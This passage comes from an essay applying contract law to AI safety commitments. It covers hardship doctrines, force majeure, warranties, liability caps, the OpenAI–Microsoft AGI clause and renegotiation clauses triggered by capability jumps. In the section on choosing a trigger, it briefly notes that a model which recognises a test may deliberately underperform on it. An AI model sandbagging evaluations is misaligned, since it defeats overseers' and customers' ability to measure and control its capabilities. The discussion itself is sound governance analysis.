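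His reasoning about ranges could help a developer that expected a capability gain but not a huge one. His treatment of the index is less secure, because a party can redescribe almost any failed forecast as a mistake about the forecasting method.

He did not cancel the contract, because ALCOA could then have sold its output at the high market price while Essex lost its long-term supply. Instead he set a new price. In cents per pound, with *C* as the contract's maximum price, *F* as the price under the old formula and *K* as ALCOA's cost:

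new price = the lower of *C* and (the higher of *F* and *K* + 1)

Assuming a maximum price of 50 cents and an old formula price of 30, Essex would pay 41 if ALCOA's cost was 40, leaving ALCOA a profit of 1 cent. If the cost rose to 55, Essex would pay 50 and ALCOA would lose 5. If the cost fell to 25, the old price of 30 would apply again. ALCOA therefore got the 1 cent at the bottom of the profit range it had foreseen instead of the 4 cents it had hoped for, and only while the maximum price allowed it.

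A monitoring contract could go wrong in a similar way. A developer might tie its monitoring fee to the price of computing power, expecting computing to be its main cost. If a stronger model then needs ten times as much computing to monitor, the fee could fall while the developer's cost rises, because the fee tracks the unit price of computing and not the number of units needed.

### Why few courts have followed it

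No higher court endorsed the ruling. According to Wirtz, the appeal judges indicated at the hearing that they thought it too generous to ALCOA, and the companies then settled on new terms. He regards this as a useful result because it got them negotiating again. But later judges had only a single trial court's opinion to consider, so those who wanted to refuse an adjustment had little precedent against them.

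Many judges also think courts should not write contracts for the parties, because judges know less about the business. Judge Teitelbaum conceded that the companies could devise a better arrangement than he could. But he had more help than most judges would, because both sides had agreed during the trial that the maximum price would be a suitable remedy if ALCOA won. His reading of the price terms was also unusual. Six years later, Posner treated the minimum price in NIPSCO's coal contract as proof that the buyer had taken the risk of falling prices. A judge who read Essex's maximum price the same way would have left the loss with ALCOA.

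Such rulings are rare partly because litigants seldom ask for them. In Wirtz's main example, the shipowner Enterprise had chartered a tanker to Asphalt International, and another ship rammed it. Repairs would have cost $1.5 million, about twice the tanker's value. The court excused Enterprise, which collected $1,335,000 in insurance. Asphalt claimed to have lost about $1.28 million in business and received nothing. Wirtz faults Asphalt's lawyers for not asking for a share under section 272(2), and he would normally require an excused party to pay fair compensation. A developer excused from protecting a hospital would then have to pay something towards replacement protection, which seems sensible when the developer has insurance and the hospital does not.

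### Countries whose courts can adjust a contract

Other legal systems treat adjustment as an ordinary remedy for hardship, meaning a change of circumstances that upsets the balance of a contract. Germany codified decades of case law on hardship in Section 313 of its Civil Code in 2002. France adopted Article 1195 of its Civil Code in 2016, ending a rule associated with an 1876 case in which its highest civil court refused to raise irrigation fees set in the 1560s. Article 533 of the Chinese Civil Code took effect in 2021.

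The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, published by the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT (2016), contain a similar rule. Independent experts from the world's major legal systems wrote them, and UNIDROIT calls them a private codification. They are not binding by themselves, but parties can choose them to govern a contract, and arbitrators sometimes consult them.

| Rule | What triggers it | Performance during talks | What a court may do |
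|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 313 | The basis of the contract changes seriously, or a shared belief behind it proves false, and one party cannot reasonably be held to the original terms | Not specified; the contract binds until someone changes it | Adjust it; a party may end it only if adjustment is impossible or unreasonable |
| France, article 1195 | An unforeseeable change makes performance excessively expensive for a party that had not accepted the risk | Must continue | Revise or end it at either party's request, if the parties cannot agree |
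| China, article 533 | A major change, unforeseeable and beyond ordinary commercial risk, makes continuing clearly unfair to one party | Not specified | Change or end it, according to fairness |
| UNIDROIT, articles 6.2.1 to 6.2.3 | Events fundamentally alter the contract's balance by raising one party's costs or lowering the value of what it receives | A request for talks gives no right to stop | End or adapt it, if reasonable |

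All four rules leave a risk with a party that accepted it, so a developer that sold three years of protection at a fixed price would face much the same objection in Paris as in New York. The default rule in Article 6.2.1 is that a party must perform even at a heavy loss, as the comments in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6* explain. UNIDROIT's definition also requires an event beyond the affected party's control, which would be a problem for a developer whose own model made the jump. These rules probably affect what a successful party gets more than who succeeds.

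The differences in wording could still decide some AI cases. Article 1195 covers rising costs, so it does little for a customer whose purchase has become useless. UNIDROIT's definition covers that customer too, and it includes events that "become known" only after signing. Section 313 also covers a shared belief that was false from the start. Under either of these last two rules, it might matter much less whether a model gained a dangerous ability before or after signing, which is the distinction between mistake and frustration in the common law.

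None of the rules sets a percentage threshold. UNIDROIT's 1994 commentary suggested that a change of 50% or more in cost or value would probably be enough, but later editions dropped the figure. A court would still have to decide whether to measure the cost of the protection alone or of the whole service, as in the earlier bank example.

German courts adjust a contract to the facts of the case rather than simply halving the loss, although Judge Teitelbaum, surveying foreign law in 1980, noted some tendency to halve it. In January 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the rent of a clothing shop that had to close for a month during the pandemic. A lower court had halved the rent. The federal judges agreed that the rent could be adjusted but sent the case back because the lower court should have considered the shop's actual losses, state aid and insurance. The tenant therefore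 had a real chance of relief, which American courts almost never offered under the general doctrines.

Parties can exclude article 1195 in their contract, and many commercial contracts do. A 2023 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court bars parties from excluding article 533 in advance. A Chinese court also cannot end the contract if the parties ask only to change it. An American developer that relies on a fixed price should therefore check which country's law governs the contract.

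Common-law courts have other ways to keep performance going during a dispute. In March 1974 Gulf Oil threatened to cut off Eastern Air Lines' jet fuel within fifteen days unless Eastern paid more. Eastern sued, and the parties agreed to a court order that kept Gulf supplying fuel at the contract price until the case was decided. The judge ruled for Eastern in October 1975, according to Open Casebook. A hospital could ask for a similar order to keep its safeguards running, but a court might refuse if it thought money would be an adequate remedy.

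### Does discharge suit a duty to protect?

No court appears to have decided what should happen after a capability jump excuses a developer from a safety commitment. The rest of this discussion therefore applies general contract law rather than settled doctrine on this question.

The argument against discharge is that a court is most likely to end a duty to protect when the protection is most valuable. The duty exists to prevent harm from capable models, and a capability jump increases both that harm and the cost of preventing it. Courts deciding whether to excuse a party look mainly at that party's burden and largely ignore the other side's losses, as Wirtz complains. If the plea succeeds, the duty normally ends completely.

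Suppose a hospital group pays $2 million a year for safeguards that cost the developer $1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm. After a capability jump, the safeguards cost $6 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. Their net benefit, whoever pays for them, has risen from $2 million to $14 million. Kovac and Aubrecht set out an economic analysis in which performance remains worthwhile as long as it costs no more than it is worth to the recipient, even if it costs more than the contract price. At the old price the developer loses $4 million a year, which may justify shifting some of the cost. But if the court ends the duty and the hospitals can't replace the safeguards, the $14 million benefit is lost.

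The premises don't always hold. If the cost rises only because chips have become scarce, the danger may be no greater than before. A duty to pause training might even become less useful after a jump, if Anthropic is right that a lone pause can let careless rivals take the lead. Discharge also frees the hospitals to spend their money elsewhere, so they lose little if another vendor can take over the next day. But after a jump that affects the whole industry, every customer would be looking for a new vendor at the same time, and those vendors would face the same attacks.

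A defender of discharge can reply that if no known filter stops the new attacks, a court cannot protect the hospitals from them by holding the developer to its promise. If the duty continued, the hospitals could claim damages, but they might also leave their systems connected because they believed the contract still protected them. Ending the duty would at least make it clear to them that they are unprotected.

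That reply is correct when a particular safeguard no longer works, but it doesn't apply when the safeguard works and has only become more expensive. It also depends on how a court describes the duty. A developer may be unable to block 99% of attacks but can still keep a promise not to run the service unless it blocks that many. The reply is strongest when a developer has published its model's weights and so can no longer switch the model off.

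### Suspending, substituting or repricing protection

Suspension works well for a duty to supply, as in the Fable 5 shutdown. Suspending only a safeguard would be dangerous, because the hospitals would keep using the model without protection. A court or arbitrator that suspends the safeguard should therefore suspend the risky use too, and release the hospitals from paying for that use. If the shortage is partial, the developer could reduce the service to the amount it can monitor. Judge Teitelbaum approved a comparable reduction when power failures at ALCOA's plant forced it to cut production. He held that ALCOA had acted fairly by cutting deliveries to Essex by the same percentage as deliveries to its own factory.

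A long suspension may leave hospitals without a tool they need, so substituting an equivalent safeguard will often be better. The American rule on partial impracticability already takes reasonable substitutes into account. But equivalence is hard to judge. Suppose a filter used to stop 99 of every 100 attacks and now stops only 90, so ten times as many succeed. If the developer also limits the model to a tenth of the patient records, and each successful attack then does a tenth of the damage, the expected harm is unchanged. But the hospitals have a less useful service and may deserve a lower price. They should also be able to test the claim of equivalence, because the developer saves money if the substitute is weaker than it looks.

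Price adjustment is the best remedy when a working safeguard exists and the developer cannot reasonably bear the whole cost. In the $20 million example, any annual price between $6 million and $20 million would leave both sides better off than if the protection ended. The hospitals have a good argument for paying nothing extra if the developer trained the model that caused the jump, or sold a fixed price as protection against exactly this risk, because in those cases the plea should fail.

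The Italian rule, as Judge Teitelbaum described it, gives more control to the party that wants to keep the contract. When performance becomes excessively burdensome, the burdened party can ask a court to end the contract, but the other party can prevent this by offering fair new terms. A hospital group could decide whether continued protection was worth the higher price. But a small clinic might be unable to afford a fair offer, and neither the clinic nor the developer would have much reason to consider harm to people outside the contract.

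Adjustment by a court also takes time. ALCOA sued in 1978 and got its new price in April 1980. A court that took as long over AI safeguards might set a price for protection against models that attackers had stopped using, so the terms that apply in the meantime could matter more than the final judgment. As long as a working safeguard exists, the French rule, which requires performance to continue during renegotiation, suits a duty to protect better than rules that leave the question open. UNIDROIT's commentary allows a party to withhold performance in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a builder needs time to comply with new safety regulations. A developer whose safeguard has failed could use similar reasoning to withhold the model until it has a new safeguard, but not to keep running the model without one.

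## Contract clauses that assign the risk in advance

A developer and a customer can settle most questions about excuse by writing into the contract who bears the risk of a capability jump. Courts use impracticability, frustration and mistake to fill gaps, so a term that covers the event normally replaces these doctrines, though it may not replace them completely. Schwartz reports that American courts disagree about whether a party can still claim frustration when the contract has a force majeure clause, and argues that under a typical clause it can. A party that wants the clause to be the only ground for excuse should say so in the contract.

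### Events beyond a party's control

A force majeure clause lists events that suspend or end a duty without liability. Most lists name wars, strikes and natural disasters, and many end with a general phrase about causes beyond a party's control. New York courts read these clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v Central Markets* (1987), the tenants of a roller-skating rink could no longer buy the liability insurance their lease required. The lease excused failures caused by labour disputes, shortages of materials, war and similar causes. The state's highest court held that losing insurance was not similar enough to the listed causes.

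A developer that relied on general wording after a capability jump would risk the same answer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* excuse either side for circumstances beyond its reasonable control and give no examples. The services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 gives several, including governmental action and power failures. An export-control order like the one that shut down Claude Fable 5 fits both clauses. A jump in the developer's own model fits neither very well, since the developer chose to train that model. A rival's release is outside the developer's control, but the developer would still have to show that the release prevented it from performing, and higher costs alone are rarely enough.

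The parties can remove doubt about who bears the risk by naming the triggering event in the contract. If the contract lets the developer suspend service whenever an outside evaluator gives the model a Critical rating, the customer bears the risk of a capability jump, no matter how foreseeable the jump was or who trained the model.

### New laws, and fees that fall due regardless

A change-in-law clause lets a party raise its price, alter the service or end the contract if a new law makes performance illegal or more expensive. Without one, a developer with fixed-price customers would probably have to absorb the higher costs, as the dairy did in *Maple Farms*.

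A change-in-law clause is less useful after a capability jump, because the jump can trigger duties under an existing law. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer's duties grow when its model crosses a threshold in the developer's framework that requires stronger safeguards, even though the law has not changed. To pass on the cost of those safeguards, the developer needs wording that covers existing duties when they first take effect. A customer has good reason to resist that wording, because the developer wrote the framework that sets the threshold.

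Other clauses require payment whatever happens to the service or to the buyer's need for it. Anthropic's spending minimum at Amazon works this way. OpenAI's force majeure clause has an exception for payment. ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) shows that the 2026 wording also has this exception. A bank that stops using a model because attackers have learned to manipulate it would still owe its minimum fee.

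### What a warranty covers

A party that gives a warranty promises that something is true or will stay true, and is liable if it isn't, even if it took care. In a three-year contract for safeguards, the wording of the warranty can decide who bears the risk of a capability jump. A developer that warrants to block 99% of a defined class of attacks bears the risk of stronger attackers. If it warrants only that it will run the filters listed in a schedule, the customer bears that risk, and the developer can keep running filters that no longer work. Under a warranty of "current industry practice", the developer has to keep up with its competitors, but the customer bears the loss if new attacks defeat everyone's safeguards.

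Anthropic's standard terms provide the service "as is". OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation, including public documentation. A customer could argue that this warranty covers the Astra system card. OpenAI would reply that it reported test results in the card and made no promise there about later attacks, which seems the better reading.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard agreements do not list the companies' safety frameworks among the documents they incorporate, and both agreements exclude understandings outside their own terms. A customer on these terms so probably has no contract claim if Anthropic weakens its Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI departs from its Preparedness Framework.

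### Strangers' claims and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims by third parties. Both developers promise to cover business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise about claims that its model hacked someone.

OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to cover OpenAI against claims related to the customer's applications or content, and "content" includes the model's output. Suppose a customer builds an agent on OpenAI's API, and an upgrade makes the agent capable of breaking into a stranger's network. If the agent does break in, the customer may have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, also make users of its agentic features responsible for what the agents do on their behalf. Anthropic's customers owe a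 narrower indemnity, which covers claims about their inputs or prohibited uses.

Both companies exclude lost profits in most cases and generally cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $60,000 a month and suffers a $5 million loss after two months could recover at most $120,000. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI has no upper limit. OpenAI also lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

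A low cap weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent losses. In the earlier worked example, the vendor could spend $0.5 million on testing to reduce the chance of a $20 million loss from 10% to 4%. With a $2 million cap, the vendor would save only 6% × $2 million = $120,000 by testing, so it would not pay for the tests.

### When the buyer of a company can withdraw

Company acquisitions can take months to complete. A material adverse change clause protects the buyer during that time by letting it withdraw after a change less severe than the doctrine of frustration would require.

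In *Akorn v Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware court found for the first time that such a change had occurred. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, had agreed to buy the American drug maker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings then fell by more than half, and the court estimated that its unreliable test data would cost about a fifth of the company's value. Akorn argued that Fresenius had known of some of these risks when it signed. The court rejected this because the clause made no exception for known risks, whereas foreseeing a risk can defeat a plea of frustration.

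These clauses usually leave the buyer with risks that affect the whole industry, unless the company being acquired is harmed unusually badly. If a new model could suddenly do a security firm's work at a hundredth of the price, the firm would call this an industry-wide change, and its buyer would reply that larger competitors had suffered less.

A developer up for sale also needs to check its promise to run the business as usual until the sale completes. In *AB Stable v Maps Hotels* (2020), the same court held that the pandemic did not count as a material adverse change under the contract. But it let the buyer withdraw because the seller had closed hotels and cut staff, departing from its past practice. A developer that halted training after a Critical rating could lose a sale in the same way, even if the halt was prudent.

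### Nineteen days without a model

Counting to its return on 1 July, Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. The two companies' standard terms would treat another outage of that length differently:

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspending service | Legal prohibition, risk to the service, customer violation, loss of a supplier, or a material increase in cost | Legal requirement, customer violation, or a security emergency caused by the customer's use |
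| Liability for a permitted suspension | None | Not expressly excluded, but other limits apply |
| Refund for a suspension | None stated | Fees non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise |
| Customer's right to leave without a breach | At any time, with notice | After an update that materially reduces functionality |

OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. Excerpts on ConductAtlas show that the agreement keeps the rule on refunds and the right to leave after a reduction in functionality.

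If a government order caused the outage, either company could suspend service. An Anthropic customer that pays by usage would owe nothing for requests it could not make, but would have no claim for lost business. An OpenAI customer with a minimum commitment of $730,000 a year would have paid $38,000 for the 19 days. The customer could argue that the law requires a refund for service it never received, but OpenAI would point out that the agreement makes the minimum non-cancellable.

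Ending the agreement would not help the OpenAI customer much. The exit right covers updates, and an emergency suspension may not count as one. The customer also has to give 30 days' notice, and service would be back by then. Under the 2025 version, any unpaid minimum falls due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it for cause. It is unclear whether leaving after a reduction in functionality counts as ending it for cause.

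The outcome is less certain if the developer voluntarily suspends the model after a Critical rating. Anthropic could cite a risk to its service as grounds if thieves were trying to steal the model, though that phrase fits less well if the danger is to other people. It can also suspend service whenever providing it would materially increase costs, a condition much easier to meet than impracticability. OpenAI has no similar right, and its definition of a security emergency depends on how the customer uses the service, so it would probably have to rely on its power to update the service.

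Losses in June may have been small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most businesses had not yet built anything significant on a three-day-old model. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed a report that Anthropic offered partial refunds to recent subscribers, but could not confirm the details.

Sergei Tokmakov, the California lawyer who wrote the Terms.Law commentary on the shutdown, recommends a compromise in which the vendor owes no damages for a legally required interruption but, whatever the cause, the customer stops paying after a stated number of days and can eventually leave with a refund. He also warns companies that resell AI features to compare their contracts with the developer to their contracts with customers. If the developer can suspend service without liability and the reseller has promised its customers uninterrupted service, the reseller bears the loss.

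### Must a customer accept a weaker model?

Terms.Law reports that businesses whose contracts let them switch models kept operating in June. Without such a clause, a vendor might offer an older model and expect the customer to keep paying. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024) suggests that an English court would let the customer refuse.

MUR had agreed to carry bauxite, an aluminium ore, from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which had to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which was likely to delay dollar payments. MUR suspended shipments under a force majeure clause that applied only if reasonable endeavours could not overcome the problem. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the cost of converting them, so MUR would have lost nothing.

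The court held unanimously that MUR could refuse the euros. The clause required reasonable efforts to perform the contract as written, and a party gives up its right to that performance only through clear words. The judges also wanted parties to know where they stood at the time, without guessing whether a court would later consider the alternative good enough.

An older, weaker model is a much poorer substitute for Fable 5 than euros were for dollars, so a hospital that had contracted for Fable 5 could probably decline it. By the same reasoning, if the hospital asked for the older model as a stopgap, a developer that had promised only Fable 5 could refuse.

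Refusing a substitute can also reduce a customer's damages if the shutdown was a breach rather than an excused event. In *Payzu v Saunders* (1919), a seller wrongly withdrew credit but offered to keep supplying the goods for cash. The buyer refused, and the court reduced its damages because accepting would have avoided most of the loss. A hospital that turned down an adequate older model might similarly lose part of its claim.

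American sales law is more flexible about payment. If regulation blocks the agreed method of payment, section 2-614 of the UCC lets the buyer preserve the deal by using a commercially equivalent method. The section also covers substitute methods of delivery, but it does not require a buyer to accept a different product.

Tokmakov proposes defining the service by what it does and setting a minimum quality for any replacement. That minimum must be measured with a test that is not already too easy for the best models. Forrester adds that companies need to test their fallback models in advance, because models behave differently even when they do the same job.

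### The clause that depended on AGI

Under Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, a large enough capability gain would end some of Microsoft's rights. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI intended to license to it only technologies that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to VentureBeat, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when a system met that definition, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then not cover that system. Microsoft therefore bore the risk of investing billions of dollars and losing access to OpenAI's most valuable product if its capabilities jumped to AGI.

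The definition left open which humans and which work to compare, and how to measure "most". Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a dispute as almost inevitable. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report that the companies also set a numerical threshold. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, they would recognise AGI only once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. Profit is easier to measure than superiority at human work, but it is a poor measure of capability. A very capable model sold cheaply might never meet the threshold, while a less capable one with no competitors might. Because the systems only had to be "able to generate" the profit, applying the test also required a forecast.

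Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI, because OpenAI alone could make one and might use that power to change or end Microsoft's rights. Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even if OpenAI achieved AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI.

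Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The fixed dates probably protected Microsoft more than the panel did, because they made less depend on the panel's decision.

On 27 April 2026, the companies removed most or all of what was left of the AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, although the announcement did not mention the research rights separately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon. The clause's vague trigger may therefore have been only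 part of the reason for the change. No court or panel ever had to apply it.

A vague trigger gives bargaining power to the party that can declare it met. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so Microsoft had to worry that it would do so too early. Under most safety commitments the incentive is reversed, because a developer that rates its own model loses money when it announces that a threshold has been crossed. Its customers have to worry that the announcement will come late or never. A panel like the one in the 2025 agreement would not solve that problem, because that panel could only review a declaration OpenAI had chosen to make. A hospital group would need the right to start an assessment itself.

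### Stating a standard and promising to keep it

OpenAI published part of its contract with the US Department of War in early 2026. The department may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract also cites a department directive dated 25 January 2023, which requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons. OpenAI said publicly that its systems would remain subject to these standards even if the government later changed them.

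Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the contract's published wording does not lock in existing law. They read the sentence about the directive as a statement of fact, which lawyers often call a recital, rather than a promise. If the department rewrites the directive, the sentence becomes out of date but nobody has broken the contract. They add that parties who want to lock in existing law normally use an explicit freezing clause, which the published text lacks.

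There is a strong argument that the department could loosen the restriction on human control, because the restriction refers to department policy without giving a date, and the department can change its own policy. The sentence about testing is more ambiguous. It says "must" and names a dated document, so OpenAI could argue that the dated version continues to apply, but the date may only identify the document. An OpenAI executive said the company had intended to refer to the law as it stood at signing, but a court would give little weight to one side's later account of what it meant.

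Some of the precedents cited prove less than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v Mottley* (1911), a railway had promised an injured couple free travel for life, but Congress later banned free passes and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the promise. The case shows that a contract cannot override a later ban, but the department could obey a relaxed directive and still test its weapons more thoroughly than the directive required. In *United States v Winstar* (1996), Congress was free to change the accounting rules for savings banks, but the government was liable for breaking its promises to particular banks about those rules. A clear promise to keep the 2023 standard might therefore give OpenAI a claim for damages, though the government has some protection when it changes a policy for everyone.

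The contract could turn the statement into a promise by saying that the department will not use the system in an autonomous weapon until the weapon has passed the tests in the 2023 directive, even if the department later amends or withdraws that directive. Private customers need similar wording. A clause saying that a developer "maintains a safety framework" would still be true if the developer weakened the framework. A hospital group can attach the current version to its contract and have the developer promise to follow it, but safeguards chosen for 2026 models may be inadequate for 2028 models.

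## How to design a renegotiation clause for capability changes

A hospital group that writes a developer's 2026 safety framework into a three-year contract needs a way to update those terms when the models become too capable for them. A renegotiation clause requires the parties to revise their agreement when a stated event, the trigger, occurs. The risk is hold-up, in which one party uses the other's dependence on the deal to extract better terms.

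### Hold-up and the default outcome

Suppose the hospital group spends $4 million connecting a developer's model to its patient records. The connection will be worth $6 million over the contract, but nothing with any other vendor. Once the money is spent, the developer can threaten to leave unless the hospitals agree to new terms. If the two sides split the $6 million equally, the hospitals get back only $3 million of the $4 million they spent. If the hospitals expect this, they won't build the connection, even though it would create $2 million of net value.

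A contract that set terms for every possible future would prevent hold-up, but nobody can write one. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied what an incomplete contract can achieve when the parties are free to replace it. In their model, the contract sets one price if the parties trade and another if they don't. A court can see whether they traded, but not who refused. If both sides are willing to trade at the original price, it stands. If trade is worthwhile but one side would refuse at that price, the parties adjust it just enough to make that side willing to trade.

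Suppose a year of protected service is worth $9 million to the hospitals and costs the developer $3 million, and the price is $5 million. A capability jump then raises the cost to $6 million. The developer would rather stop than continue at the old price, so the parties raise the price to $6 million. Earlier research could have held the cost to $5.5 million, but the price would then have risen only to $5.5 million, giving the hospitals the whole saving. A developer that expects this has little reason to do the research. Hart and Moore conclude that the parties' freedom to replace a contract severely limits how it can revise its own terms.

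Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey reached a more hopeful result in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (1994). They assumed that a contract can set the default outcome, which a court will enforce if talks fail, and can give one party all the bargaining power, for example by making delay expensive for the other. A developer with that power will offer the hospitals exactly what they would get from the default and keep the rest, so it gets the full benefit of any cut in its own costs. The hospitals gain nothing from the talks, but if the default is continued service at a known price, their $4 million connection is still worth building.

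This solution works less well for safety research. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch showed in 1999 that a contract the parties can renegotiate may be no better than no contract if one side's investment mainly benefits the other. Improving a filter is that kind of investment, because it makes the service safer for the hospitals without making it cheaper to run. It also raises the value of what the hospitals get if renegotiation fails, and the developer can't bargain that value away from them. A renegotiation clause can therefore protect a customer that comes to depend on a model, but the contract needs a separate duty or payment to get the developer to improve its safeguards.

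### What happened when other contracts reopened

The best evidence on renegotiation comes from infrastructure. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers more than 1,000 contracts from 1985 to 2000 under which private companies ran public services in Latin America and the Caribbean. The parties renegotiated 30% of them, or 41.5% excluding telecommunications. The share was about 10% in electricity, 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation. Most of the contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but when the parties renegotiated, they did so after an average of 2.2 years.

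Companies requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and the two sides jointly requested the rest. Customers' charges rose in 62% of cases and fell in 19%. In 69% of cases, the company got more time to make the investments it had promised. Guasch suspects that some bidders won by offering terms they never expected to keep. An AI developer could do the same by quoting hospitals a low fixed price for three years of safeguards, then renegotiating the price once the hospitals had no easy way to leave.

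Guasch did not count scheduled price reviews, or changes the contract had provided for, as renegotiations, so his figures cover contracts that were reopened without a suitable clause. He recommends that governments refuse to renegotiate unless a well-defined trigger occurs, and that the contract state how the adjustment will work. He also recommends waiting at least five years before the first price review, which is far too long for AI.

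Contracts were renegotiated less often where a regulator existed (17%, compared with 61% where none did). The rate was also lower for contracts that set performance targets (18%) than for those that specified what the company had to invest (70%). These are simple comparisons, and the contracts probably differed in other ways. Still, they give some support for writing safety commitments that specify a result, such as the share of attacks blocked, instead of a list of filters to run. Competition also seems to matter. Guasch attributes the low rates in energy and telecommunications partly to governments having other suppliers to turn to, and a hospital group with a second model ready to use would be in a similar position.

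Long-term gas contracts have used planned reviews for decades. A typical European contract ran for twenty years or more, tied the gas price to oil prices, and let either side request a review every few years if the buyer's market had changed substantially for reasons outside the parties' control. If talks failed, arbitrators set the price. After 2008, gas became cheaper on Europe's trading hubs than under many of these contracts, and buyers demanded reviews. In 2013 arbitrators ordered the Russian supplier Gazprom to repay the German utility RWE part of what RWE had paid since May 2010, and added market prices to the contract's price formula.

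Gas normally keeps flowing at the old price during a review, and arbitrators can correct the payments afterwards, so a slow decision does limited damage. But they can't retroactively protect a hospital that spent three years with a weak safeguard. A vague clause can also produce a surprising price. In a dispute between Atlantic LNG of Trinidad and Spain's Gas Natural, arbitrators set a two-part price that depended on whether the buyer sent the gas to Spain or New England. Gas Natural argued that the arbitrators had exceeded their powers, but a federal court in New York upheld the award in 2008.

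### Recording the assumptions

The clause should start by listing the parties' assumptions, with numbers and dates. For the hospital group, these might include the model version, its scores on named hacking tests, the share of attacks the filters block, and the cost of monitoring as a percentage of the cost of running the model. If one of these figures changes, the parties can argue about how much it changed without first arguing about what they had assumed.

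The contract also has to say whether the record is a warranty or only a starting point for measuring change. For example, a statement that the filters block 99% of attacks could be read either way. The parties should also keep a copy of the model as it was at signing, if the developer can store one securely, so that later tests can show whether an ability is new.

A developer may not want to show customers its forecasts of its next model's capabilities. It could instead deposit a sealed copy with a third party, for an arbitrator to open only if talks fail. A developer that had privately expected the jump could then hardly claim to be surprised by it. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) gives some theoretical support for keeping information private during talks and revealing it later. In its mechanism, messages stay private while the parties renegotiate but become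 verifiable when they carry out the contract. In a standard model of performance pay, this removes the threat of renegotiation completely. A sealed forecast is a much cruder device, and the paper's result does not show that it would work.

### Choosing a trigger

Both sides can manipulate a benchmark score, even though it looks like the most objective trigger. A developer that wants a low score can give the model little computing power, few attempts or poor tools. A customer that wants a cheaper deal can look for the setup that gives the highest score. The contract therefore has to specify the setup as well as the test. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform on it.

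Public test questions leak into training data, and even good tests become too easy. Private questions help with the leaks. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry group MLCommons runs privately, with reserve questions it can swap in. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secure computation for one confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute, so secrecy doesn't have to cause much delay. But private questions don't stop a developer from submitting a weaker version of its model, and once models can answer every question, new ones of the same difficulty don't help. Somebody needs the power to replace the test, and it shouldn't be the developer alone.

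A developer's declaration that its model has crossed a threshold avoids some of these problems, because the developer has the best information and can combine many kinds of evidence. But the developer will often lose money by making the declaration, and it can change the definitions, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level in advance. When the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level were still missing, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A contract can lock in the definitions by attaching a dated copy.

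A hospital group's clause should bring in stricter safeguards as soon as the developer announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm Astra's Critical rating after making that announcement, and waiting for confirmation would leave the hospital group exposed in the meantime. The later finding can determine how long the safeguards stay in place.

### What outside assessors can see

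An outside assessor has less reason to delay than the developer, and since October 2026 some assessors have had much better access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can require redactions of material such as customer data and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. It also reports that Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluators. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish, so a customer should check an assessor's tier before treating its silence as reassurance.

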